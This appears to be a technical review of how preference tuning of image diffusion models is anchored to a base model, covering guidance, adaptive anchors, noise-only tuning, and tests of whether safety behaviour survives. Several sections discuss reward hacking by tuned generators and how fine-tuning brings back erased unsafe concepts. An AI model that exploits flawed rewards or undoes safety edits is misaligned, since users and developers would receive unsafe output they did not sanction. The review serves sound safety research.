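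In the bird example, suppose guidance changes the base model's shares from 60% sparrows, 30% crows and 10% parrots to 80%, 18% and 2%. At β = 1, the hidden reward is log(0.02/0.10) ≈ −1.61 for a parrot and +0.29 for a sparrow, and this gap of 1.90 outweighs the parrot's extra point of ordinary reward. The optimum then has 5% parrots, compared with 23% when the reference is unguided. At β = 0.25, the optimum has 53% parrots with the guided reference and 86% with the unguided one.

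### How two changes can cancel

The penalty that Cao and colleagues use is not this KL divergence. It is the squared difference between the guided velocities of the tuned and base models. If training changes the prediction with the prompt by δ_prompt and the blank prediction by δ_blank, the guided velocity changes by

γ · δ_prompt + (1 − γ) · δ_blank.

At a guidance scale of 3, the guided prediction changes by 3δ_prompt − 2δ_blank, where δ_prompt and δ_blank are the changes in the predictions with the prompt and with a blank prompt. The two terms cancel when δ_blank is 1.5 times δ_prompt. At a guidance scale of γ, they cancel when δ_blank is γ/(γ − 1) times δ_prompt, or about 1.29 times at a scale of 4.5.

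Continuing the example, suppose training raises the prediction with the prompt from 2 to 4 and the blank prediction from 1 to 4. The changes are 2 and 3, so the penalty at scale 3 is zero, but the models differ at other scales:

| Guidance scale | Base model's velocity | Tuned model's velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |

Cao and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage because the sampler uses only the combination. That is reasonable if nobody changes the guidance scale. They tested each guided model only at its training scale, so their results do not show what happens when a user picks another.

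Cancellation can also affect prompts outside the training set, since all prompts share the blank prediction. If the blank prediction rises by 3 while the prediction for an unfamiliar prompt stays the same, the guided velocity for that prompt falls by 6. The penalty would reflect this only if training included the prompt.

An unguided penalty constrains the prediction with the prompt but not the one with a blank prompt, although both come from the same weights. At a guidance scale of 4.5, a change of 1 in the blank-prompt prediction shifts the guided velocity by −3.5 without increasing the penalty. A change of 0.1 in the prediction with the prompt becomes 0.45 after guidance, so its squared size is about 20 times the value in the penalty. Whether they penalise the guided or unguided prediction, developers should log changes in the prompted and blank-prompt predictions separately and test the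 tuned model at several guidance scales.

### Does a guided reference help?

Cao and colleagues trained their method with and without guidance, scoring image quality on the separate DrawBench prompts:

| Training reward | Guidance in training | Task score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | No | 0.94 | 0.54 | 21.91 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.96 | 0.97 | 22.07 |
| Legible text | No | 0.94 | 0.83 | 22.23 |
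| Legible text | Yes | 0.97 | 0.79 | 22.16 |

The large gain in ImageReward on the GenEval task may come partly from guidance at test time, because the model trained with guidance generated its test images at a guidance scale of 4.5, while the model trained without it used none. On the text task, both models used 4.5 at test time, and the advantage in ImageReward disappeared. Guided training still reached higher text accuracy in fewer steps, 200 against 300, so it may well be the better recipe. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference, because guidance also changed the images that the model trained on.

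Another comparison was meant to show the effect of the hidden reward. The guided run trained on text accuracy alone ended with a PickScore of 22.16, higher than the 21.88 of an unguided run trained on both text accuracy and PickScore. But the unguided run without PickScore in its reward had reached 22.23, so the run trained on both was a weak baseline.

Cao and colleagues recommend measuring the base model's image quality before choosing the scale. Its HPSv3 score was −0.76 at a scale of 1, 7.46 at 2, 9.96 at 4.5 and 10.04 at 6. Early in training, the model improved faster at 4.5 or 6 than at 1 or 2, but at 6 the images became oversaturated and performance fell sharply after 150 steps. A developer should probably choose the lowest scale at which the base model already works well.

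*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cancellation by training the tuned model's plain prediction to match the base model's guided one. The tuned side then has only one prediction, so no second change can cancel the first. With no reward, this penalty would teach the model to produce images like the base model's guided ones without using guidance. Users who add guidance afterwards therefore partly apply it twice. On the text task, adding guidance at a scale of 3 raised ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.04 but lowered text accuracy from 0.92 to 0.87.

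### Finding a strength

Penalty weights from different papers are hard to compare, even when the penalties look alike. Cao and colleagues give their frozen-reference penalty a weight of 0.0001 and average the squared difference over coordinates. If they instead took half the sum over 65,536 coordinates, the equivalent weight would be about 0.000000003.

Developers therefore need a sweep for their own model and reward. A workable one goes as follows:

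1. Choose strengths spaced by a factor of about three, and include a run with no anchor.
2. Train every strength with at least three seeds, and use the matched-reward protocol of Passaro and colleagues to compare the runs at several reward levels.
3. If the best strength is at the edge of the range, extend the range. Repeat the most promising strengths with other learning rates and with new seeds.

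The strongest anchor that still lets the model train is not always the best. RAM with β = 4 never reached a GenEval reward that runs with weaker anchors reached on every seed.

Published comparisons often select settings by reward alone, which can make a method look worse at preserving the base model than it would with other settings. Shin and colleagues swept learning rates and strengths for every method they tested, then chose the best setting whose reward rose steadily on three seeds. For Flow-GRPO on the few-step generator SANA-Sprint, that setting had a strength of 0.001, the weakest nonzero value they tried. Flow-GRPO then lost much of its variety and ImageReward at four steps. Some of that loss may come from choosing the strength by reward.

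Many developers tune a model through low-rank adapters, small sets of weights added to the frozen network. They can also move the tuned model part of the way back to the base, without a new training run, by multiplying the adapters by a number between 0 and 1. Jacq and colleagues varied this multiplier when they traced the trade-off between reward and FID for DRaFT.

The right strength also depends on the reward term. In an ablation on legible text, Cao and colleagues kept the frozen-reference penalty at 0.0001 and changed only the reward term. In one version, the push towards a good image shrinks as the model's prediction approaches that image. In the other, the push depends on the prediction of an older copy of the model, so it can continue after the current model has reached the target. The first version ended with a text accuracy of 0.94 and an ImageReward of 0.83, and the second with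 0.34 and −1.74.

For the first 100 steps, text accuracy, which was the reward, rose about as quickly in both runs, but ImageReward fell from the start in the run that failed. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem during those steps. Developers who change the reward term should repeat the sweep.

### Letting the strength vary by image

A fixed strength holds back good changes along with bad ones, so some methods set the strength separately for each generated image. Three recent rules do this in different ways:

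- **Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (ADRPO)** uses a strength of β₀ − A, where A is the image's advantage, its reward minus the average for the same prompt. Better images get a weaker pull.
- **GARDO** applies the penalty only to images that the training reward ranks much higher than other reward models do.
- **Centered Reward Distillation** uses a strength of β · r, with the raw reward r scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Better images get a stronger pull.

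The rules disagree most about the images that matter most for reward hacking. Suppose the average reward for a prompt is 0.5 and the full strength is 1 under every rule:

| Image | ADRPO | GARDO | Centered Reward Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good image, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploit that other reward models rank low, reward 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit that also fools the other reward models, reward 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
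| Failed image, reward 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

ADRPO comes from Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*. For flow models, its loss is A‖v − u‖² + (β₀ − A)‖v − v_base‖², where u is the velocity that leads to the generated image. The two weights add up to β₀, so for a single image the loss is smallest at

v = v_base + (A/β₀)(u − v_base).

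With v_base = 1, u = 3 and β₀ = 1, an advantage of 0.5 puts the target at 2, and an advantage of −0.5 puts it at 0, away from the bad image. Without the anchor, the push away from a bad image would have no limit, so the second target would not exist. If the advantage is 1.5, the anchor's weight becomes −0.5 and the target overshoots u, landing at 4. ADRPO clips advantages to a fixed range, and a developer can prevent a negative weight by keeping the upper limit below β₀.

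ADRPO gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than ORW-CFM-W2, the velocity-anchor method with a fixed strength. This gain may not come from the adaptive strength, because ORW-CFM-W2 also has a different reward term, which can only give bad images less weight and cannot push the model away from them. With ADRPO, Stable Diffusion 3, which has 2 billion parameters, also matched attributes to objects better than models with 4.8 and 12 billion. Adapting the strength is risky when the reward is flawed, because an image that exploits the flaw gets a high advantage and therefore a weak anchor.

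### Penalising only suspicious images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, try to identify exploits directly. For each image, they compute the share of the batch that it beats on the training reward, then subtract its average share on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, to get a gap. An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy but only 20% and 30% on the others has a gap of 0.70. The KL penalty applies to the roughly 10% of images with the largest gaps. GARDO also resets its reference periodically and gives a bonus to good images that differ from the others for the same prompt.

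After 2,000 training steps on GenEval, with HPSv3 as a judge that neither the reward nor the gate used, the results were:

| Run | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No anchor | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Fixed anchor on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Gate and resets | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Gate, resets and diversity bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

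The gate and resets together recovered 61% of the HPSv3 score and 69% of the diversity lost in the run without an anchor, at nearly the same reward. This is good evidence for the combination, though the table does not show how much each contributed. The fixed anchor preserved more, but its reward had reached only 0.81, so the comparison is not at equal reward. Adding the bonus raised diversity above the base model's, which is also a change from the base model.

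As He and colleagues acknowledge, the gate depends on the other reward models. If those models also overrate an image that exploits the reward, the image gets no penalty. Because the gate uses rankings, it can find the most suspicious images in a batch but cannot detect that the whole batch has become worse. When there are no ties, an image beats just under half of the batch on average, whichever reward is used for the ranking, so the average gap is always zero even if every image has deteriorated. The gate also does not respond to a model that repeats one good picture, because it assesses images one at a time.

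### A stronger pull on better images

Zhu and colleagues argue for tightening the anchor as the reward rises, because bad images need large corrections and a model that already scores well has more to gain from exploiting the reward. Their full method raised GenEval from 0.63 to 0.93 and ImageReward on DrawBench from 0.87 to 0.98.

On legible text, the method with adaptive strength reached an accuracy of 0.92 and an ImageReward of 0.87. DiffusionNFT, another reward-weighted method for flow models, reached a higher accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81. The two methods stopped at different accuracies, so some of the ImageReward gap may reflect how far each one trained. The evidence for adapting the strength is a learning curve and sample images, which show faster training than with a fixed strength and little change in quality.

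Under this rule, if every image for a difficult prompt scores 0, nothing pulls the model back towards the base on that prompt. Training on other prompts can still change its style or variety there, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. Setting a small minimum strength for every image would keep some pull towards the base in these cases.

Centered Reward Distillation also changes the average strength of the pull. If the mean reward rises from 0.63 to 0.93 during training, the average pull grows by almost half. To find out whether adapting the strength to individual images helps, developers should compare this method with one that pulls equally on all images but matches its average strength throughout training.

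### Changing only the input noise

Developers can also limit drift by freezing the generator G and tuning only its input noise. In HyperNoise, a method by Eyring and colleagues, a small network adds a shift f(z) to each noise vector z.

The approach offers a guarantee that ordinary tuning lacks: the KL divergence between the images cannot exceed the divergence between the noise distributions. The noise fully determines the image, so the chain rule splits the noise divergence in the same way as it splits the divergence between sampling paths:

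KL(noise) = KL(images) + average KL(noise that leads to a given image).

The last term is never negative, so KL(images) ≤ KL(noise). Suppose four noise vectors are equally likely, and two give sparrows and two give crows. If tuning changes the probabilities of the two sparrow vectors from 0.25 each to 0.40 and 0.10, the noise divergence is about 0.10, but the image divergence is zero.

Adding 1 to a standard normal noise coordinate gives a divergence of ½ × 1² = 0.5. The images can therefore diverge by at most 0.5, however complicated the generator is. The shift can change the probability of any kind of image by at most 38 percentage points.

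Shin and colleagues show that the model can still reach the KL optimum under this restriction. Multiplying each noise vector's probability by exp(r(G(z))/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one makes the frozen generator produce exactly the tilted distribution. In the bird example, every noise vector that produces a parrot becomes more likely by the same factor. The noise vectors that produce a given image therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the last term in the chain rule is zero and the two divergences are equal.

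### Where the noise guarantee weakens

The guarantee is useful only if the noise divergence is small. SD-Turbo starts from 16,384 noise values. Shifting each by 0.1 gives a divergence of ½ × 16,384 × 0.01 ≈ 82, which allows almost any change in the images.

HyperNoise also trains with an approximation, the penalty ½E‖f(z)‖². When the shift varies with z, the exact divergence has an additional term, which can be large. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, which limits how quickly the shift can vary. Eyring and colleagues prove that when L is below 1, the omitted term is at most −log(1 − L) − L per coordinate. With L = 0.1, this bound is about 0.005 per coordinate, or about 88 across all coordinates for SD-Turbo.

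The approximation especially underpenalizes lost variety. If f(z) = −z in one coordinate, every noise value in that coordinate becomes 0. The exact divergence is infinite, but the penalty is ½E[z²] = 0.5, the same as for a constant shift of 1. This example violates the condition on L, and training starts from f = 0, where the approximation is accurate. A developer can check for the problem later by measuring the spread of the shifted noise.

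Shin and colleagues use a more flexible network, a flow model that generates the noise, and train it without the reward's gradient. They replace the KL penalty with a velocity penalty that weights all times equally, so the exact guarantee does not apply to their logged penalty either.

### What noise-only tuning preserves

In tests, freezing the generator protected it well compared with direct tuning. Eyring and colleagues trained SANA-Sprint on a sum of four preference and prompt-matching scores, then measured GenEval, which was not part of the reward:

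| Sampling steps | Base model | Direct tuning | HyperNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Although all the training used one step, the improvement carried over to other settings, while direct tuning did more damage as the number of steps grew. The table has no run that tunes the weights with an image-by-image anchor. Such a run would show whether the benefit comes from freezing the generator or from having a penalty at all.

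Shin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a five-step protein generator. After direct tuning with Flow-GRPO, none of the generated structures were designable, meaning no amino-acid sequence designed for them was likely to fold into the intended shape. Noise tuning produced far more designable structures and reached a higher reward.

The approach also works on older generators. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) introduces LeNO, which learns noise corrections from reward scores alone, and tests it on models including DF-GAN, a one-step generative adversarial network. The evidence for DF-GAN is a set of sample images, which cannot show how much variety the generator kept.

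Jacq and colleagues argue that HyperNoise is limited because changing the initial noise mainly produces low-frequency changes, such as broad shifts in colour, and cannot alter fine texture. When they rewarded similarity to the words "Picasso" and "watercolor", HyperNoise mostly turned images blue and white instead of adopting the styles. It also had a higher FID than their method at similar rewards.

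These results are consistent with the guarantee, because a KL limit does not directly limit FID. A model can drop half of its outputs at a divergence of only 0.69, however different the lost images were from the rest. Some useful changes also go beyond texture. HyperNoise raised SANA-Sprint's score for placing objects correctly from 0.41 to 0.51, and its counting score from 0.64 to 0.71.

*HyperAlign* (2026) gives training more freedom by predicting a set of adapter weights for each input. It matched or beat HyperNoise in the same one-step training setting. However, it loses the guarantee because it changes the generator.

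Before choosing, developers can test what the frozen generator can do by drawing N images for each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. The resulting distribution's KL divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 2.5 for N = 32. In the tests by Shin and colleagues, the best of 32 images raised SD-Turbo's aesthetic score from 6.09 to 6.57, slightly above the 6.46 that their tuned noise reached with a single image. If the best images are good enough, noise tuning is sensible to try first. If none are suitable even with a large N, developers will probably have to change the generator's weights and use an anchor to preserve its other behaviour.

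## Checking whether safety behaviour survived

Unsafe images are usually a small share of a generator's output, so a model can lose much of its safety behaviour while its distance from the base model and its average scores barely change. Developers have to test for this loss separately, and they first need to know which safeguards the tuning can affect.

### Where safety behaviour lies

Developers can remove unsafe images from the pretraining data so that the generator never learns to draw them. They can also train the model to prefer safe images, or edit a finished model's weights so that prompts for a concept produce something else, which is called concept erasure. All of these safeguards lie in the weights, so later tuning can weaken them.

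The safety behaviour may depend on the weights of the text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors for the image generator. *SafeText* (2025) trains this encoder to change the vectors of unsafe prompts substantially while barely changing those of safe prompts. If preference tuning freezes the encoder, the vectors stay the same, but the generator could still learn to respond to them differently.

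Other safeguards are separate from the model. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) describes the two most common: a filter that blocks prompts before generation and a classifier that rejects finished images. Tuning doesn't change either safeguard, but it changes the images that reach the classifier. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) reports that images from fine-tuned models triggered the classifier less often when it should have rejected them. Developers should therefore test the generator with both safeguards off, and then test the whole system.

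An anchor preserves the base model's faults as well as its strengths. Suppose the base model answers a prompt with an unsafe image 5% of the time. If the reward does not distinguish safe images from unsafe ones, the tilted distribution also has 5% unsafe images. If the reward is one point higher for safe images, the unsafe share falls to 1.9% at β = 1 and 0.1% at β = 0.25, so a stronger anchor (larger β) leaves more unsafe images.

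In *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern when they trained the image model SDXL on pairs of safer and less safe images. Their method, which has no reference model, improved safety more than Diffusion-DPO, which adapts direct preference optimisation to diffusion models and anchors them to the base model. The anchor may not explain the whole gap, because their method also trains directly on the preferred images.

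The reference model also has to include any safety changes. If developers erase a concept and then anchor to the original pretrained model, the anchor pulls the model back toward producing that concept. A distillation anchor can do the same if its teacher is a diffusion model that predates the edit. Developers should make the frozen copy after the last safety change and check that any teacher is at least as safe as that copy.

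### Why an average distance can miss the failure

Suppose tuning raises the share of unsafe images from 0.1% to 1% but leaves the relative odds within each category unchanged. The KL divergence is then

KL(tuned, base) = 0.01 · log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. In the bird example, the tilt at β = 1 had a divergence of 0.07, five times as much, and all it did was make parrots more common.

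Even an exact KL penalty allows this tenfold rise if the reward slightly favours unsafe images, in which case the failure would be reward hacking rather than drift. The rise multiplies the odds of an unsafe image by 10.1, which requires a reward advantage of β · log 10.1 ≈ 2.3β, or only 0.58 points at β = 0.25.

The change can be much larger on risky prompts. Suppose all the unsafe images come from 2% of prompts, and the unsafe rate on those prompts rises from 5% to 50%. The overall rate again goes from 0.1% to 1%. The divergence on those prompts is 0.83 nats, but the average over all prompts is only 0.017.

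Distances between samples can be even less sensitive. The squared maximum mean discrepancy grows with the square of the share of unsafe images added, so an extra 0.9% adds only about 0.00008 times the squared discrepancy between unsafe images and the base model's usual output. The squared W2 distance grows roughly in proportion to the share, but it can be small if an unsafe image differs from a safe one only in a person's clothing.

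Small training batches make the problem worse. If 1% of images are unsafe, 79% of 24-image batches contain no unsafe images, so an anchor that compares such batches usually has none to penalise.

### Unsafe images before and after preference tuning

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) provides some of the few direct before-and-after rates. It introduces Diffusion-KTO, which learns from images labelled as liked or disliked, and compares it with Diffusion-DPO. Both methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic v2, a public collection of people's choices between generated images, and kept a penalty for moving away from the base model. An automatic checker then counted NSFW images ("not safe for work", mostly sexual or violent content):

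| Test prompts | Base model | Diffusion-KTO | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| HPSv2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The rates rose slightly in all four comparisons. The paper uses 2,500 images per model for its quality scores on Pick-a-Pic. If it used the same number here, the rise from 4.4% to 5.4% would be about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

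The training data are a plausible cause, because many of the prompts that users entered for Pick-a-Pic were NSFW. PickScore, the reward in several of the anchor experiments, was trained on the same dataset. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports more NSFW images after tuning on PickScore than on HPSv2, even when the prompts were harmless. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) raises the same concern and notes that the developers of HPSv2 cleaned many of its prompts to reduce NSFW content. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) recommends removing NSFW content from preference data before training.

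### Preference scores that favour sexualised or biased images

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested the rewards more directly. They froze the weights of three one-step generators (SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a distilled PixArt-α). For each image, they followed the reward's gradient to find input noise that would give a higher score. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a woman of a stated race holding a phone.

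Optimising for PickScore raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PixArt-α optimised for PickScore had the largest average increase in NSFW images of any generator and reward combination, at 25 points. Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything above "neutral" on a four-level classifier as NSFW, so the NSFW figures include mild cases.

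This experiment searched for noise separately for each image, so the rates do not predict the effect of tuning the weights. They do show that optimising for the reward can make sexualised images more likely even when the weights are frozen. Developers who tune only the input noise should therefore run the same safety tests as those who tune the weights.

Other rewards changed who appeared in the pictures. When the prompt did not mention race, optimising for ImageReward or HPS turned more than 80% of images of Black subjects into images that a classifier labelled White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of images first labelled female were labelled male after optimisation. In separate tests on matched images, scores for pictures of people at work tended to follow the share of women in each occupation in US employment statistics.

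*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that attractiveness correlated with the scores of PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, all of which learned from human preferences. The correlation was weakest for ImageReward, and a more detailed caption removed it. CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor, which did not learn from preference comparisons, did not show the same pattern.

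*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) raises a good objection to some bias tests. Its audit edited the skin tone of people in images, and scores fell as the pixels moved away from their original values in either direction. A lower score for an edited face may therefore reflect a penalty for editing rather than for a skin tone. The objection is weaker against the noise experiment, where the rewards changed newly generated images with no editing.

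### Removed concepts can return

The clearest evidence that safety behaviour can disappear comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a set of images. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned it on images they had not chosen to bring those concepts back. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of test images that showed the erased content:

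| Erasure method | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 55% | 84% | 14% | 95% |
| EraseDiff | 32% | 88% | 0% | 69% |
| SHS | 40% | 85% | 8% | 89% |
| SalUn | 84% | 87% | 36% | 94% |
| MACE | 28% | 32% | 4% | 39% |
| UCE | 65% | 67% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The rates for unsafe content are high partly because the test used only prompts that were likely to produce it. UCE looks stable on this task, but it initially removed little of the content, so developers need to look at the final rate as well as the increase.

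Erased content also appeared when nobody had asked for it. In one example, a model that had unlearned cars drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane. A safety test therefore needs harmless prompts as well as risky ones.

A small amount of training can bring back an erased concept. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from a model, then trained it on four photographs of a dog using DreamBooth, a method for teaching a model a new subject. When they had used ESD to erase guns, the success rate of prompts for a gun rose from 2% to 24%. It rose to 6% when they trained a low-rank adapter instead, and to 10% with a third fine-tuning method.

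Their defence erases the concept without changing 30 of the model's attention heads, the units that determine which parts of the input to combine. These 30 are heads whose outputs change little during ordinary fine-tuning. After the dog training, the gun rate was 6% with this protection and 34% without it.

The ablation suggests that the choice of heads matters less than the theory implies. Protecting 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones gave a rate of 4% after the same training. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 test prompts, so the difference between 4% and 6% may be a single image. Protecting the stable heads worked better against adversarial prompts. One attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 42% for random heads and 38% for the least stable ones, but most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their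 method gives no general guarantee if someone trains the model on the erased concept.

Standard quality scores can improve while safety gets worse. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models built with eleven safety methods on harmless captioned photographs. FID to real images improved for all eleven, and none of their CLIP scores fell. The AdvUnlearn model's FID improved by 57 points, but its safety score after fine-tuning was among the worst.

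The size of the safety loss in that benchmark is less clear. Its robustness score is 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the rise in harmful output, so an unchanged model scores 0.5 and a lower score means more harm. If the tables follow this formula, AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 corresponds to a rise of 1.7 percentage points, and harm rose for four of the eleven methods and fell for seven. After fine-tuning on non-English captions, six methods averaged below 0.5. These results support testing after each update, but they are weaker evidence of the general "safety collapse" that the paper describes.

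None of these experiments used a preference reward. Preference tuning usually trains on the model's own images and includes an anchor, so it may bring back less erased content than ordinary fine-tuning. But it can change the same weights, and a reward such as PickScore may score some of the erased content highly.

### Training safety directly

Some methods make safety part of the reward. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trains a diffusion model on its own images with a reward that steers it away from unsafe content. On I2P, a standard set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, nudity detections fell from 646 to 15. Rates of hateful and violent images also fell, although the training prompts focused on nudity. The model's GenEval score rose from 42% to 48%, so the safety training did not make it worse at following ordinary prompts.

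A safety reward can change what a model generates for harmless prompts. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, describes tuning a model against an NSFW classifier. The prompt "swimsuit" mostly produced people wearing swimsuits before tuning and swimsuits laid flat afterwards. Whether that is a success depends on what the user wanted, so developers should check harmless prompts that are close to the unsafe ones.

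Han and Lee freeze the generator's weights, so it keeps everything the base model learned, and train a small network to monitor sampling. At selected steps, the network estimates whether the image is becoming unsafe and sets how strongly to steer it away from unsafe content. To discourage large changes, the network's reward includes a penalty on the squared distance from the point the unmodified generator would have reached. The method needs intermediate steps, so it does not work with a one-step generator.

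### The missing tests for likelihood-free anchors

The main texts of the papers on feature-space, Wasserstein and distillation anchors do not report whether safety behaviour survived preference tuning. Jiang and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts with PickScore as the default reward, a combination with a known risk of producing more NSFW images. They warn that their method can follow undesirable preferences in the reward, but report only preference, quality and prompt-following scores. Hwang and colleagues measured reward and FID for their proximal method for one-step generators, as did Jacq and colleagues for moment matching. Beyler and Bach tested their alternative to Wasserstein regularisation on handwritten digits, so their experiments had no safety behaviour to measure.

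Lee and colleagues come closest to testing whether safety behaviour survives tuning. In their experiment on avoiding unsafe images, their method reached a higher safety reward than the methods they compared it with. This shows that a sample-based method can teach safety, but not that its anchor would preserve safety while the model learned something else.

*A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025) presents DETONATE, a benchmark that could support such a test. It has about 25,000 prompts from hate-speech datasets, covering race, gender and disability, and about 100,000 pairs of a hateful and a non-hateful image. Vision-language models and human annotators labelled the images, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The hateful images are all recognisably hateful without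 their prompts, so the benchmark misses images that are offensive only when paired with a prompt.

Prasad and colleagues also replace the KL term in direct preference optimisation with a Wasserstein distance or a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL. Both terms compare how well the tuned and reference models denoise the paired images, and neither is a W2 distance between the models' outputs. Like the other safety rewards, their method trains the model to be safer, so it does not show whether a Wasserstein anchor preserves safety when the model is tuned for something else.

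For now, any claim about how well each anchor preserves safety behaviour is an inference. The arithmetic suggests that a small average distance from the base model gives little assurance about rare outputs. The fine-tuning studies show that erased concepts can return easily, but the size of this risk under each likelihood-free anchor is unknown.

### A safety test for a tuned model

Developers can run the following test without computing any likelihoods:

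1. **Build a separate prompt set.** It should include prompts that ask for unsafe content, harmless prompts that are close to them, ordinary prompts about people of different genders and races, and prompts for every erased concept. Set aside part of it for the final test and never train on that part.
2. **Anchor on the training part too.** If safety prompts make up 2% of the anchor's batches, raising their share to 20% gives them ten times the weight. For a one-step generator, the image-by-image anchor is a reasonable choice because it responds in proportion to the share of changed images. Leave out cases where the base model's own image is unsafe, and use a safety reward for those prompts.
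3. **Fix the threshold and the number of images before tuning.** For example, require 95% confidence that the unsafe rate on harmless prompts is below 0.1%. For prompts where the base model already fails more often, set a maximum increase over its rate.
4. **Generate enough images.** If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so no failures in 3,000 images bounds the rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. With one failure, the same bound requires about 4,700 images, and with two it requires about 6,300.
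5. **Have people check the detector.** They should review every flagged image and a random sample of the others.
6. **Repeat the test after every change.** This includes new adapters, guidance scales and numbers of sampling steps. If users can fine-tune the model, developers should also fine-tune a copy on harmless images and test that.

Detecting a small increase takes many more images than bounding a rate. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, 3,000 images from each model should show about 3 failures for one and 30 for the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, developers need about 23,500 images from each model.

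A low average can also hide a prompt that always fails. If one prompt in 1,000 gives an unsafe image every time and the rest never do, the average rate is 0.1%. For the most serious prompts, developers should set a separate limit on each prompt's failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a prompt fails less than 10% of the time requires 29 images without a failure.

The human check in step 5 matters because detectors make far more errors than these thresholds allow. Compared with majority votes from three people on 250 images, Alam and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 10% of safe images and missed 11% of unsafe ones. At those error rates, a rise in the true rate of unsafe images from 0.1% to 1% would increase the share of flagged images only from 10.1% to 10.8%. False alarms are probably rarer on ordinary prompts, since the 250 images came from harmful categories. Reviewing the flagged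 images removes the false alarms but not the misses. If the detector misses 11% of unsafe images, finding none in 3,000 images puts the upper bound on the true rate at 0.11% rather than 0.10%.

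## Text models whose likelihoods cannot be computed

Unlike ordinary language models, which write one token at a time, diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once, so they cannot compute the KL penalty. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that starts from a block of 256 random tokens and refines the whole block in about 12 passes on average. In each pass, the network gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every position. The sampler keeps the tokens with the most certain predictions and replaces the rest with new random ones. Other models, such as LLaDA and Dream, start from masked (blank) tokens instead.

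The probability of an answer depends on how the sampler fills in the masked words. Suppose the correct answers to a prompt are "San Diego" and "Los Angeles", equally often. With both words masked, the network gives each option a probability of one half at each position. If the sampler fills in both words at once, "San Diego" has a probability of one quarter, and so does "San Angeles". If it fills in one word and then runs the network again, "San Diego" has a probability of one half. Computing an answer's probability exactly requires summing over every sequence of steps that could produce it, and a sampler that fills in 256 tokens one at a time can do so in more than 10⁵⁰⁰ orders.

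DiffusionGemma can also write from left to right with the same weights, which gives exact likelihoods. But these likelihoods are for a different sampler, which scores 84.2% on the AIME 2026 maths problems, compared with 69.1% in diffusion mode. A KL penalty computed from them could miss drift in the diffusion outputs.

### Anchors built from token predictions

The most direct anchor takes a partly masked text x_t, runs both models on it, and adds up the KL divergences between their predictions at the masked positions:

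E Σ KL(p_tuned(· | x_t), p_base(· | x_t)).

*A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that the per-step KL penalty for image diffusion carries over to discrete diffusion almost unchanged. Each term can be computed exactly because both distributions cover a finite vocabulary. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) proves the matching bound for masked models, which is that the divergence between whole generation paths is at least as large as the divergence between the final texts.

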